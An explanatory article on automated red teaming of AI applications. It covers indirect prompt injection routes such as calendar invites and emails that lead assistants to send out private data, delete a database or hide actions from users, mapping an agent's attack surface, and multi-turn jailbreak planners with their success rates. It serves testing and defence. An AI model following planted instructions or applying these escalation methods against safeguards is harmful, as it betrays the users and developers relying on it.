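# Coverage in automated red teaming: multi-turn, cross-surface and multimodal attacks on AI applications

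## What an automated red-teaming tool attacks, and what coverage means

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. In automated red teaming, software does much of this work, usually with a language model (the attacker model) that writes or plans the attacks. The target is a whole application, which includes a language model, its tools and memory, the developer's instructions and any safeguards around them.

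An office assistant might read email bodies, calendar entries, shared documents, web pages and attachments. It might also be able to send an email, create a calendar event, edit a document and save a memory for later conversations. Strangers can get text into all five of the places it reads, so each is an untrusted source. Together with the chat box, these sources make up the assistant's attack surface. Its four actions are its action tools, and they limit the damage an attack can do. Five sources and four actions give twenty routes from a stranger's text to a real change, and testing one route reveals little about the others.

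### How the assistant's context comes together

The model inside the assistant only turns text into more text. For every request, the surrounding program gathers what the model needs into one input, called the context or prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists what goes into it at Google: the earlier conversation, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message and any retrieved data. The retrieved data grows as the work proceeds. If the user asks about tomorrow's meetings, the model first produces a tool call, a structured request for calendar data. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Saved memories enter the context in much the same way, as text from an earlier session.

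*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data segments (documents, tool outputs, web pages and memory). The model should follow instructions in s and u but treat everything in d only as data. An attacker who controls one segment of d tries to insert text that the model will act on.

A language model has no mechanism that enforces the line between d and the rest. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a submitted value as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because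 they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that the problem may never go away entirely. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. The phone company fixed that by moving the commands to a separate channel.

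Developers use role tags to mark each part of the context as system, user, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to rank these roles. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how far the tags govern the model's processing. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations for identical web text placed inside different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of a tag. Then they wrapped an entire conversation in user tags, including passages written in the style of the model's reasoning. The classifiers rated those passages 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning and 2% likely to be user text, so the writing style had more effect than the tag.

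The same measurement predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In a separate experiment with forged reasoning, Ye and colleagues kept each argument but rephrased it to remove the model's characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Because wording matters so much, a target's resistance to one phrasing gives a tester only weak evidence that it will resist another.

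### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is untrusted text that gets a model to follow instructions against the wishes of its developer or user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an attacker model it trained, distinguishes two forms by where the text comes from. In a direct injection, the user types the text to try to override the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might try to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund rules. In an indirect injection, the text is in third-party content that the application reads while working for an honest user. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it.

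Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person at the keyboard. They pointed out that when an application retrieves text, people with no access to the application can remotely plant instructions in that text, and they demonstrated this on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send messages.

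A jailbreak, by contrast, tries to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on making a weapon. Willison (2024), who gave prompt injection its name, objected to people using the two terms interchangeably. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definition, which requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, so coaxing a forbidden answer from a model with no application around it is not prompt injection. Usage still varies. Shi and colleagues count jailbreaks as one type of direct injection, while Wallace and colleagues treat them as a separate class.

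The difference matters in testing because a good score on jailbreaks is little evidence that a model resists injections. Shi and colleagues note that even a model that never produces harmful content could follow planted instructions, because they look legitimate to it. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an assistant, but it becomes harmful when the request comes from an attacker.

### From a calendar entry to an unwanted email

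An attacker needs only an employee's email address to start an attack on the office assistant. The attacker sends a meeting invitation whose description includes, among ordinary details, what looks like an unfinished task to send certain information to an outside address. The invitation appears in the employee's calendar. The next morning, the employee asks the assistant to review the day's meetings and handle any follow-ups. The model calls the calendar tool, and the program adds the entries, including the planted task, to the context. If the model treats that task as part of the employee's request, it generates a call to the email tool, and the program sends the message, though the employee may see only a summary of the day.

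Each of those steps can fail on its own, so a tester learns more by recording them separately. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a red-teaming system from Google researchers, illustrates its method with almost the same route. In this example, the target retrieves the planted text in all four tests and reaches the email tool in two. A confirmation step blocks one branch, and the branch from the calendar into saved memory remains untested. Reporting only two successes in four tests would leave out the untested branch.

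Researchers have carried out attacks like this on commercial products. Dataconomy (2025) described a demonstration against ChatGPT in which a calendar invitation led the assistant to search private emails and send their contents to the attacker, whether or not the user accepted the invitation. *Invitation Is All You Need! (2025)* covers attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar events and shared documents. In January 2026, Willing's *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt* reported another calendar attack on Gemini, found by the security firm Miggo. According to SecurityWeek, the attack leaked summaries of private meetings by writing them into a new calendar event. Creating an event can therefore also leak data, even though it looks like the most harmless of the office assistant's four actions.

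### The test loop

Automated attacks of this kind descend from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). People had previously written test cases by hand. The DeepMind team instead had one language model generate questions, passed them to a chatbot, and used a trained classifier to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged replies to 18,444 of the half a million questions, or 3.7%.

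Many current tools add a step to that sequence, and the result is a loop:

1. Propose. The attacker model receives a scenario, usually an ordinary user task paired with an attacker's goal, and writes a candidate attack.
2. Run. The testing program puts the text in its place, say a calendar description, and runs the target from start to finish. This is one attempt.
3. Judge. A program, a language model or both decide whether the attacker's goal came about.
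4. Revise. After a failure, the attacker model gets information about what went wrong and writes another candidate.

The loop ends at the first success or when the budget of attempts runs out. In AUTOPI, a judge model reads the record of a failed attempt and picks a cause from a fixed list, such as that the target treated the text as data and ignored it, or flagged it as out of place. The attacker model then uses that diagnosis to write a new version. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker model broke more cases when it could refine one attack step by step than when it made independent attempts.

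An automated red-teaming loop is only as reliable as its judge. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a small test of a deliberately vulnerable chatbot in which the grading model marked 93.33% of the cases as passed. A manual check found one break that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. Those percentages correspond to fifteen cases, so the grader had missed one of the two breaks.

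### Success rate and coverage

The main result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or of scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two shares can differ widely. If a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and succeeds exactly once in 70 of them and never in the other 30, the ASR is 7% by attempt and 70% by scenario. The scenario-level rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows, so some papers report ASR@k, the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts.

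Coverage measures how much of the application, or of the range of possible attacks, a test dealt with. It is always a share of some list, which might contain untrusted sources, tools, routes between sources and tools, techniques (ways of constructing the attack text) or consequences (the harms an attack aims at). Exercised coverage is the share of items the test reached, and success coverage is the share where at least one attack worked.

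Suppose two testers each run 100 scenarios against the office assistant. Tester A has found that a fake system notice in the body of an email works well, and uses it in every scenario to make the assistant send a message. Tester B spreads the scenarios evenly over all twenty routes and draws on a list of ten techniques.

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken (ASR by scenario) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
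| Routes tried | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Routes with at least one success | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Techniques with at least one success | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tester A's headline result is more alarming, but A has learned much less about the assistant than B has. If the developer trains the assistant to resist fake notices in emails, A's next run may show an ASR near zero even though the other nineteen routes are as open as before. B's figures are also limited, because one success on a route shows that the route is open but not how easily attacks on it succeed. ASR and coverage should therefore be reported together.

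This kind of narrowing appeared in the first experiments. When Perez and colleagues rewarded their question-writing model for provoking offensive replies, the rate of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%. But 78% of the model's questions contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

### Two test beds

Much of the research on injections uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each environment pairs every user task with every attacker goal. For example, a user might ask how many appointments there are today, while the attacker plants text to get a security code sent to a stranger. The first version had 629 pairs. The version that Damianakis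 and Psounis used has 949, of which 560 belong to the workspace, so an overall average depends heavily on that environment.

After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a judge model because a strong injection might hijack the judge as well. They also measure how many user tasks the target completes, with and without attacks, because an assistant that did nothing would otherwise look perfectly secure.

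Damianakis and Psounis found on AgentDojo that one attacker can succeed more often than another while covering fewer techniques. They ran several attackers against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. With equal compute, CtH, an attacker trained by rewarding it for successful attacks, broke 84.1% of the scenarios, while AUTOPI, which tries a broad range of techniques, broke 42.9%. Yet even in a longer run, CtH's successful attacks used only 21 of the 34 techniques on the researchers' list, and over 99% of those attacks included a claim of authority. AUTOPI's successful attacks used 31 techniques. The comparison favors AUTOPI because it builds its attacks from that same list, but it still covered more techniques than CtH when the researchers compared equal numbers of successes.

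The second test bed, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPI Arena), grew out of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The organisers released 41 scenarios: 18 in which the target uses tools such as email or shopping services, 15 in which it works on code, and 8 in which it operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists later rounds up to August 2026.

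Each IPI Arena scenario opens partway through a conversation, with one marked spot for the attacker's text. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker uses a fake marketing message to try to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeds only if a program confirms that the harmful action took place and a judge model finds that the final reply conceals it from the user. The attacker sees the conversation in advance and knows the exact action to aim for. Few real attackers would have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues present their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks (one message and the reply to it).

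Both test beds fix in advance where the planted text goes, so a tester who runs all 949 pairs and all 41 scenarios still learns nothing about a source the designers left out.

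## Mapping the application's attack surface before testing

A tester of a new application first has to work out where an attacker's text could get in, a step that security testers call reconnaissance. The tester may start with a full specification of the application's tools and permissions, with recordings of sample runs, or with only a chat window. The resulting map lists the untrusted sources, the access tools that read them, the action tools, any stored state such as saved memories, and the possible paths from sources to actions.

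### Sources, sinks and paths

This kind of map comes from taint analysis, which checks ordinary software by tracing data from places an outsider controls (sources) to operations that could do damage (sinks). *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) applies both terms to an agent's tool calls. A source is a call whose output enters the context and may carry an attacker's text, and a sink is a call whose input can cause side effects, such as running code, changing a file or leaking data. For the office assistant, reading the inbox is a source and sending an email is a sink.

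An analyst can follow a value through ordinary code from source to sink, but an agent passes text through a language model, and the code doesn't show what the model will do with it. The attacker's words may not appear in the harmful tool call. In some of the 400 test scenarios that accompany *Ghost in the Agent*, drawn from 20 open-source agent frameworks, the attacker's text only influences which action the agent takes. It is therefore safest to assume that a path exists wherever a source and an action tool can meet in the same context.

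A path on the map is only a candidate for testing. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes TrustProbe, a tool that searches agents' code for paths to dangerous functions, using a list with 115 entries for TypeScript alone. TrustProbe reports a vulnerability only after confirming that attacker-controlled data travels the path and that an attacker could exploit it.

### Mapping from the specification

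Developers who test their own application can begin with its documentation. Before running any tests, ASPIRE, by He and colleagues, reads the agent's role, tool specifications and connected environments. It matches each environment, such as a mailbox or calendar, to the tools that retrieve its content, identifies the tools that could cause harm, and draws candidate paths from the retrieval tools to the harmful ones. These paths form the first version of a behaviour graph, which ASPIRE updates as it tests. Some paths end in the assistant's reply instead of an action tool, because a planted email can do harm by corrupting a summary. *SIRAJ*, by Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, also starts from a definition of the agent and generates initial test cases that cover a range of harms, risk sources and sequences of tool calls.

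A specification covers every declared tool, including those that users rarely need. But it may not show how the application behaves in practice, for example whether the calendar tool returns an entire description or only its first lines. The tester has to run the application to find that out.

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. It assumes that the application's data already contains malicious instructions, and looks for ordinary user requests that bring them into the context. It reports each finding as an ingestion path, which is a source and the tool that read it. Two tools may read the same mailbox, one to search it and one to summarise it, and the developer needs to know which one brought the instruction into the context.

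PI-Hunter first analyses the tools, their interfaces and the file types they accept. It then writes separate requests for each suspicious source, such as a request to check unread emails and quote them, to make it more likely to expose hidden text. A judge model reads the record of each run, and PI-Hunter revises the requests, for example by asking about a longer period. When it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that path so the search moves on to others. By default, it starts with five requests and revises them over ten rounds.

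The researchers measured source recall, the share of compromised sources that the tester found. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest set of planted attacks, recall was 0.255 for an attacker agent that explored freely and 0.834 for PI-Hunter. The gain was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where recall rose from 0.516 to 0.681.

A separate experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target's model, measured how much the map itself helped. When PI-Hunter started from general requests about the application's domain, it found 19% of the compromised sources. It found 35% when the starting requests drew on information about all the sources together, and 48% when it wrote separate requests for each source. Precision, the share of reported sources that really were compromised, rose from 23% to 78%. Even with the map, PI-Hunter missed about half of the compromised sources. The test environment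 was simulated, and He and colleagues have yet to test PI-Hunter on live applications.

### Finding injection points in sample runs

A web agent clicks, scrolls and types in a browser. Any page it visits may have dozens of places where strangers can write, and the agent's specification lists none of them. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) finds these places by monitoring the agent during a task. The operator supplies an ordinary task, such as replying to open issues in a code repository, along with login details and a list of attacker's goals, such as deleting the repository. MUZZLE runs the task in a simulated web of connected applications. It records the page elements the agent encounters and all the traffic between the agent and its language model, so it doesn't need the agent's code.

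One model condenses this record into a list of steps, each with an action, a page element and an address. Another model picks out elements that could hold an injection and scores them from 0 to 1 based on how visible they are to the agent, what privileges an attacker needs to write there, and how much text fits. MUZZLE then puts a harmless placeholder in the top-ranked element and repeats the task to see where it appears in the agent's context. If a later attack fails because its text was cut short or never reached the agent, MUZZLE tries the next element. If the full text reached the agent but had no effect, MUZZLE rewrites the text.

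In the repository application, MUZZLE identified an issue's title, description and comments as places for an injection. Comments worked best, partly because anyone with an ordinary account can add one. Across four applications, three language models and two agent designs, MUZZLE found 44 distinct attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, and a person checked each one. The most detailed results are for a GPT-4o agent, which was run five times on each of eleven pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the mapping method works with any model.

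Three of the attacks crossed from one application into another. In one, text on a classified-ads site sent the agent to a separate database application, where the agent deleted a table. The user's task didn't involve that database, so a map covering only the applications needed for the task would have left it out.

A map drawn from sample runs covers only what those runs visit. If every sample request to the office assistant is about today's meetings, the assistant may never open an attachment, and attachments will be missing from the map. With a specification, the tester can write at least one request for every access tool.

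### Mapping through a chat window

Outside testers often have neither the specification nor the traffic. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker in this position, who cannot see the system prompt, the choice of tools, or the tools' inputs and outputs, and knows only roughly what the tools do, for example from public descriptions. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which covers customer-service bots and similar assistants, points out that probing a hosted agent also costs money and counts against rate limits with every exchange.

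Testers can avoid some of those exchanges by first collecting information without contacting the agent. For example, Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* describes how companies that embed an agent in their web pages leave traceable links between the pages and the agent. The tester can then question the agent directly, inspect its metadata and probe its programming interfaces.

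*Know Your Agent* (Eliav, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) automates black-box reconnaissance, which relies only on what an outsider can observe. It builds on the practice of conventional penetration testers, who gather information throughout an attack. The framework defines what knowledge an attacker tries to extract from an agent, how each piece helps with an indirect injection, and which of the agent's weaknesses it exploits. The tool probes the target, builds a profile of it and uses that to write stronger attacks. The researchers evaluated the tool on agent-security benchmarks and a real coding agent. For the office assistant, a profile might record which calendar fields it reads and whether it asks the user before sending an email.

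An agent's answers about itself are model output, so it may leave out a tool or invent one. A tester can check an answer by, for example, putting a harmless marker in a calendar entry and asking for a summary of the day. If the marker appears in the summary, the agent can read that field, but a missing marker is inconclusive because the agent may have read it and left it out.

Keeping the tool list secret gives a developer little protection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) explains that injected text can do the attacker's reconnaissance. Once in the context, it can get the model to look for files, other agents and places to store data, even if the attacker didn't know which application would read it. Developers therefore have good reason to give their testers the full specification, because a test through the chat window alone may miss paths that a real attack would find.

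### A map of the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant's specification is available, and that its editing tool works only on a document that is already open in the conversation. The map then looks like this:

| Untrusted source | Access tool | Send email | Create event | Edit document | Save memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | Read inbox | Yes | Yes | Once a document is open | Yes |
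| Calendar entries | List events | Yes | Yes | Once a document is open | Yes |
| Shared documents | Open document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web pages | Fetch page | Yes | Yes | Once a document is open | Yes |
| Attachments | Open attachment | Yes | Yes | Once a document is open | Yes |

All twenty paths are possible, because one model reads all five sources and can call all four action tools. Sixteen need only the planted text and a user request that leads the assistant to read it. The other four also need an open document, so a test of those paths needs a user request that involves one. A developer can close a path by changing permissions. For example, switching off the email tool whenever a web page is in the context would close the path from web pages to email.

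The sources also differ in how easily a stranger can write to them. Anyone with the employee's email address can send an email, an attachment or an invitation. To use a shared document, an attacker must have permission to edit it or get the employee to accept a new one. A web page matters only if something leads the assistant to it.

Saved memories need their own entry in the map as stored state. A stranger can't write to them directly, but an injection that reaches the memory tool can leave text there for a later conversation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that an injection may come hours or days before the event that triggers it. Stored text adds four paths from memory to the action tools, and a test that starts every run with an empty memory cannot exercise them. Created events and edited documents can also carry text forward, because the assistant may read them later.

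### What maps miss

Maps often leave out short metadata. An entry for "shared documents" suggests the text inside them, but the assistant may also read file names when it lists a folder. Event titles, email subject lines and chat channel names can carry text too. Some tests exclude such fields on purpose. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan ran its automated attacker, Shade, on 85 recorded agent runs and accepted only injection points that could hold text of any length. That rule suits a test of how a model handles strong attacks, but it excludes most titles and file names, so the results don't show how safe those fields are.

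An application can gain tools after the tester has mapped it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect applications to outside tools and data, lets a running program request a list of a server's tools and add their descriptions to the model's context. A new server can therefore add both sources and actions, and the tool descriptions are themselves text from outside. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) notes that plugins, functions registered at runtime and handoffs between agents often hide security-relevant connections from an analyst who reads the code. Fixed lists of dangerous tools can also miss new tools. For example, *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) identifies sensitive actions by a preset list of tool names, so a new tool would count as harmless until someone added it to the list.

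Content from other agents is easy to mistake for trusted text. Suppose a colleague's scheduling agent reads an email from outside the company and writes a summary into a shared document. The summary looks like internal text, but the email's sender may have influenced all of it. The map should record where such text came from as well as which agent wrote it.

An assistant can read some sources only after an earlier step leads to them. An email may link to a page the assistant would not otherwise visit, and that page may link to a file on another site. A map drawn before testing can't list these pages and files individually, so the tester has to add them as they appear in the records of test runs.

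### How the list changes a coverage figure

Coverage is the percentage of listed paths that were tested, so changing the map changes the score even when the tests and the assistant stay the same. A tester who exercises all 20 paths in the table can report 100% coverage. If a colleague then adds email subject lines, event titles and file names as separate sources, the map has eight sources and 32 paths, and the same tests cover 62.5% of them.

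A coarser list raises the coverage figure instead. A tester who never tries attachments covers sixteen of the twenty paths, or 80%, but if the list treats attachments as part of emails, the same testing covers sixteen of sixteen, or 100%. Two coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same list, so a tester who reports one should publish the list with it, including its date and anything left out on purpose.

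## Planning an attack over several turns of conversation

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker model sends a message and uses the reply to write the next one. Each request can look ordinary by itself. For example, someone typing in the office assistant's chat box might first ask how it sorts email, then which messages concern salaries, and only later ask it to send something out.

Most research on planning multi-turn attacks deals with jailbreaks. A tester can use the same planners for injections by giving them a different goal, such as getting the assistant to email a stranger, but the success rates may differ.

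### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, treat multi-turn red teaming as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. It has five parts:

- The state is the conversation so far.
- The action is the attacker's next message.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible reply from the target. The message and the reply together extend the conversation, which becomes the next state.
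- The reward is a number, such as a scoring model's estimate of how harmful the reply is.
- The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of rewards that come later.

The attacker's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A good policy maximises the total expected reward, so the attacker may send a message that achieves nothing now if doing so makes a later message more likely to succeed.

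The number of possible conversations grows quickly with the number of turns. An attacker with only four messages to choose from at each of five turns has 1,024 possible sequences. It also gets little feedback during the conversation, because the reward usually comes only at the end, when the attack succeeds or fails.

### Why credit is hard to assign

If an attack succeeds after five messages, the attacker needs to know which of them mattered. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is most serious in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making actions that led to high rewards more likely.

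Suppose an attacker model holds 32 conversations about the same goal, and eight succeed. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each conversation with the group's average:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the mean is 0.25. Each successful conversation scores about 1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. In the basic method, every message receives the score of its whole conversation. Training therefore encourages a useless second message if the fourth one worked, and discourages a good opening if the attacker's later messages made the attack fail.

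*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such errors are by removing one earlier exchange at a time from finished conversations and having the target answer the final message again. In successful conversations, 47.1% of the removals made the final answer safe, and the attack still worked after the rest. In failed conversations, 5.9% of the removals made the attack succeed, which suggests that the removed exchange had been hindering it. Some of these changes are probably chance, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

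Successful conversations usually began with harmless messages and then moved toward the attack's goal. Failed ones often raised the goal too early or never raised it. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

The training method TRACE gives a message in a successful conversation more credit if removing it makes the final answer less harmful. In failed conversations, it puts more of the blame on messages that differ from what usually works at that stage. TRACE's success rate was about 25% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest earlier reinforcement learning method's.

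### Gradual escalation with backtracking

The early planning methods involved no training. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, in which the attacker opens with a harmless question about a subject and asks for a little more each turn, often by referring to something the target has just written.

The automated version of the attack used GPT-4 as the attacker model. GPT-4 wrote each question from a description of the method, some successful examples, a log of its earlier questions and summaries of the replies. A judge model then checked whether the target had refused. After a refusal, the program backtracked by deleting the question from the target's copy of the conversation while keeping it in the attacker's log. The attacker could then use the refusal to write a better question, and the target had no record of it. If the target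 hadn't refused, other judges estimated how far the reply fulfilled the goal and passed the result to the attacker. Each run lasted up to ten rounds.

Backtracking works only if the attacker can edit the conversation, as some chat interfaces allow, or control its history through a programming interface. A stranger who sends emails to the office assistant's user can't erase an email the assistant has already stored. A test that allows backtracking may therefore overstate what this stranger could do.

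Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. Against GPT-4, the average success rate was 56.2%, but at least one of the ten runs succeeded on 98% of the tasks. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. Both models date from 2023, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between the two measures shows how much an attacker gains by starting again. The researchers also used Crescendo to make chat systems generate images they would normally refuse to create.

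### Choosing from a list of techniques

Crescendo follows one strategy throughout a conversation. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta that gives the attacker model a list of seven techniques. Before each message, the model reasons about the target's latest reply, the available techniques and the next step. If the target refuses, the model can switch to another technique in the same conversation.

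On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, GOAT's ASR@10 was 97% against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, both of which are old models. GOAT's list of named techniques makes it easy to measure which ones were covered, but it does little to steer the attacker toward techniques outside the list.

### Planning first and keeping lessons

*PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2025) combines a plan written in advance with adaptation during the conversation. It works in three phases:

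1. Planner. The attacker model looks up plans that succeeded on similar goals and writes a new plan, using up to two of them as examples.
2. Primer. It sends the harmless-looking early steps of the plan, adapting each to the conversation. A scoring model marks every reply out of ten. If a reply scores below seven, the program backtracks and the attacker tries again with the scorer's comments.
3. Finisher. The attacker now aims directly at the goal, with the conversation from the primer phase as fixed background. It keeps trying until a reply scores above eight or the budget runs out.

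After a successful attack, the program saves the plan to use on later goals. The result for one goal can therefore depend on the order in which the tester runs the goals.

The researchers compared PLAGUE with other planners on 200 goals from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. One of these planners, ActorBreaker, builds its plan around people or things connected with the harmful subject. Each method could send the target at most six messages per attempt, and the researchers counted the better of two attempts. The table gives the share of goals reached under their stricter yes-or-no judgement.

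| Target | ActorBreaker | Crescendo | GOAT | PLAGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 31.8% | 31.3% | 44.5% | 66.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 26.0% | 68.0% | 66.8% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.2% | 81.2% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21.7% | 35.2% | 14.2% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8% | 82.5% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

The paper's headline result for o3 is higher, at 81.4%, because it uses a score that gives partial credit. On Claude Opus 4.1, the standard version of PLAGUE did worse than Crescendo. Using Crescendo as the finisher raised PLAGUE's result to 46.7%, but the researchers made that change after seeing the first result, so the new figure may overstate the method's performance somewhat. All five targets are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

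Bhuiya and colleagues also built PLAGUE from GOAT by adding one part at a time. On o3, backtracking raised the success rate from 44.5% to 47.0%, and written feedback raised it to 59.0%. Adding a plan left it almost unchanged at 58.2%, and adding memory of earlier successes raised it to 66.2%. On Opus 4.1, backtracking added more than ten percentage points, while memory added less than one. A tester therefore can't assume the planner that worked best on one target will work best on the next.

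### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PLAGUE's memory changes the attacker model's input but not the model itself. Other researchers train the attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

Belaire and colleagues divide the work between two policies, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. The high-level policy reads the goal and the conversation and writes a guide, such as a persona or a line of questioning. The low-level policy turns the guide into a message, one token at a time, without seeing the goal. Training teaches the high-level policy to choose guides with a high value:

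Q(s, g) = E[R(v) − R(a) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the conversation so far, g is the guide, a is the attacker's message and v is the target's reply. R scores how harmful a text is in its context, and E is the average over possible messages and replies. Subtracting R(a) favours messages that look harmless but draw out a harmful reply. V(s′) is the expected value of continuing from the new state, s′, so an opening message can get credit for a success several turns later. To assign credit within a message, the method masks one or two tokens at a time and measures how the score changes.

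The attacker was trained on an 8-billion-parameter open model and had five turns to achieve each HarmBench goal. When the targets could see the whole conversation, it succeeded on 62.5% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B and 41.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. The best of seven rival methods reached 41.0% and 20.0%, respectively. When Llama could see only the latest message, the full system succeeded on 75.2% of goals, while a version trained without the high-level policy succeeded on 31.2%.

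Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, use a single policy, which writes private reasoning before each message. Their method, DialTree-RPO, has this training objective:

maximise E[r(g, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, g is a goal (no longer a guide), y is the conversation that the attacker's policy π produces with the target, and E averages over goals and conversations. The reward r is 1 if a safety classifier rates any of the target's replies as harmful enough, and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π_ref, the model at the start of this training, and the constant β sets how large the penalty for moving is.

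The method searches for good conversations by growing a tree. At each turn, the attacker writes four alternative messages for every open conversation, and the target answers each one. The program sets aside successful conversations and drops any that have gone off topic or contain malformed output. If too many remain, it keeps a random sample. Because the branches share an opening, training can compare different messages sent from the same point, which makes it easier to work out which messages contributed to a success. In smaller experiments on three targets, the tree raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points compared with running separate conversations. Removing all pruning lowered the rate by about 25 points.

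The all-or-nothing reward also meant that training penalised everything in a failed conversation, including the markers that separate the attacker's reasoning from its message. As a result, the share of unusable outputs rose from almost zero to over 70%, until the researchers exempted those markers from the penalty.

Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker against a target with only one billion parameters, then tested it on 12 other models with 200 HarmBench goals. The attacker had one conversation of up to five turns per goal and didn't use the tree. It succeeded on 81.5% of the goals on average, compared with about 37% for X-Teaming, the strongest earlier method. Its success rate ranged from 53.5% on gpt-oss-20b to 90% on GPT-4.1-mini. It reached 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet, where no earlier method had passed 26%. The targets, which also include GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0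 Flash, all date from 2024 or 2025, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute rates.

Allowing more turns helped only up to a point. DialTree-RPO improved as the turn limit rose from one to five but did slightly worse at seven, perhaps because the single reward came too late to guide training. PLAGUE levelled off at six turns. Bhuiya and colleagues attribute this to the attacker model, which began to lose context from earlier turns and drift from its goal.

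### Do several turns beat one?

Many papers report that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-message attacks. *AutoAdv* (2025) gives success rates of 86% for five turns and 35% for one. *M2S* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people holding multi-turn conversations succeeded over 70% of the time, while automated single-turn attacks on strong defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. But an attacker with five turns has five chances to succeed, and the second comparison is also between human and automated attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a fair test because it gave each method one attempt at the same harmful intents. It also found that multi-turn attacks did better, although a separate system wrote the single-turn prompts.

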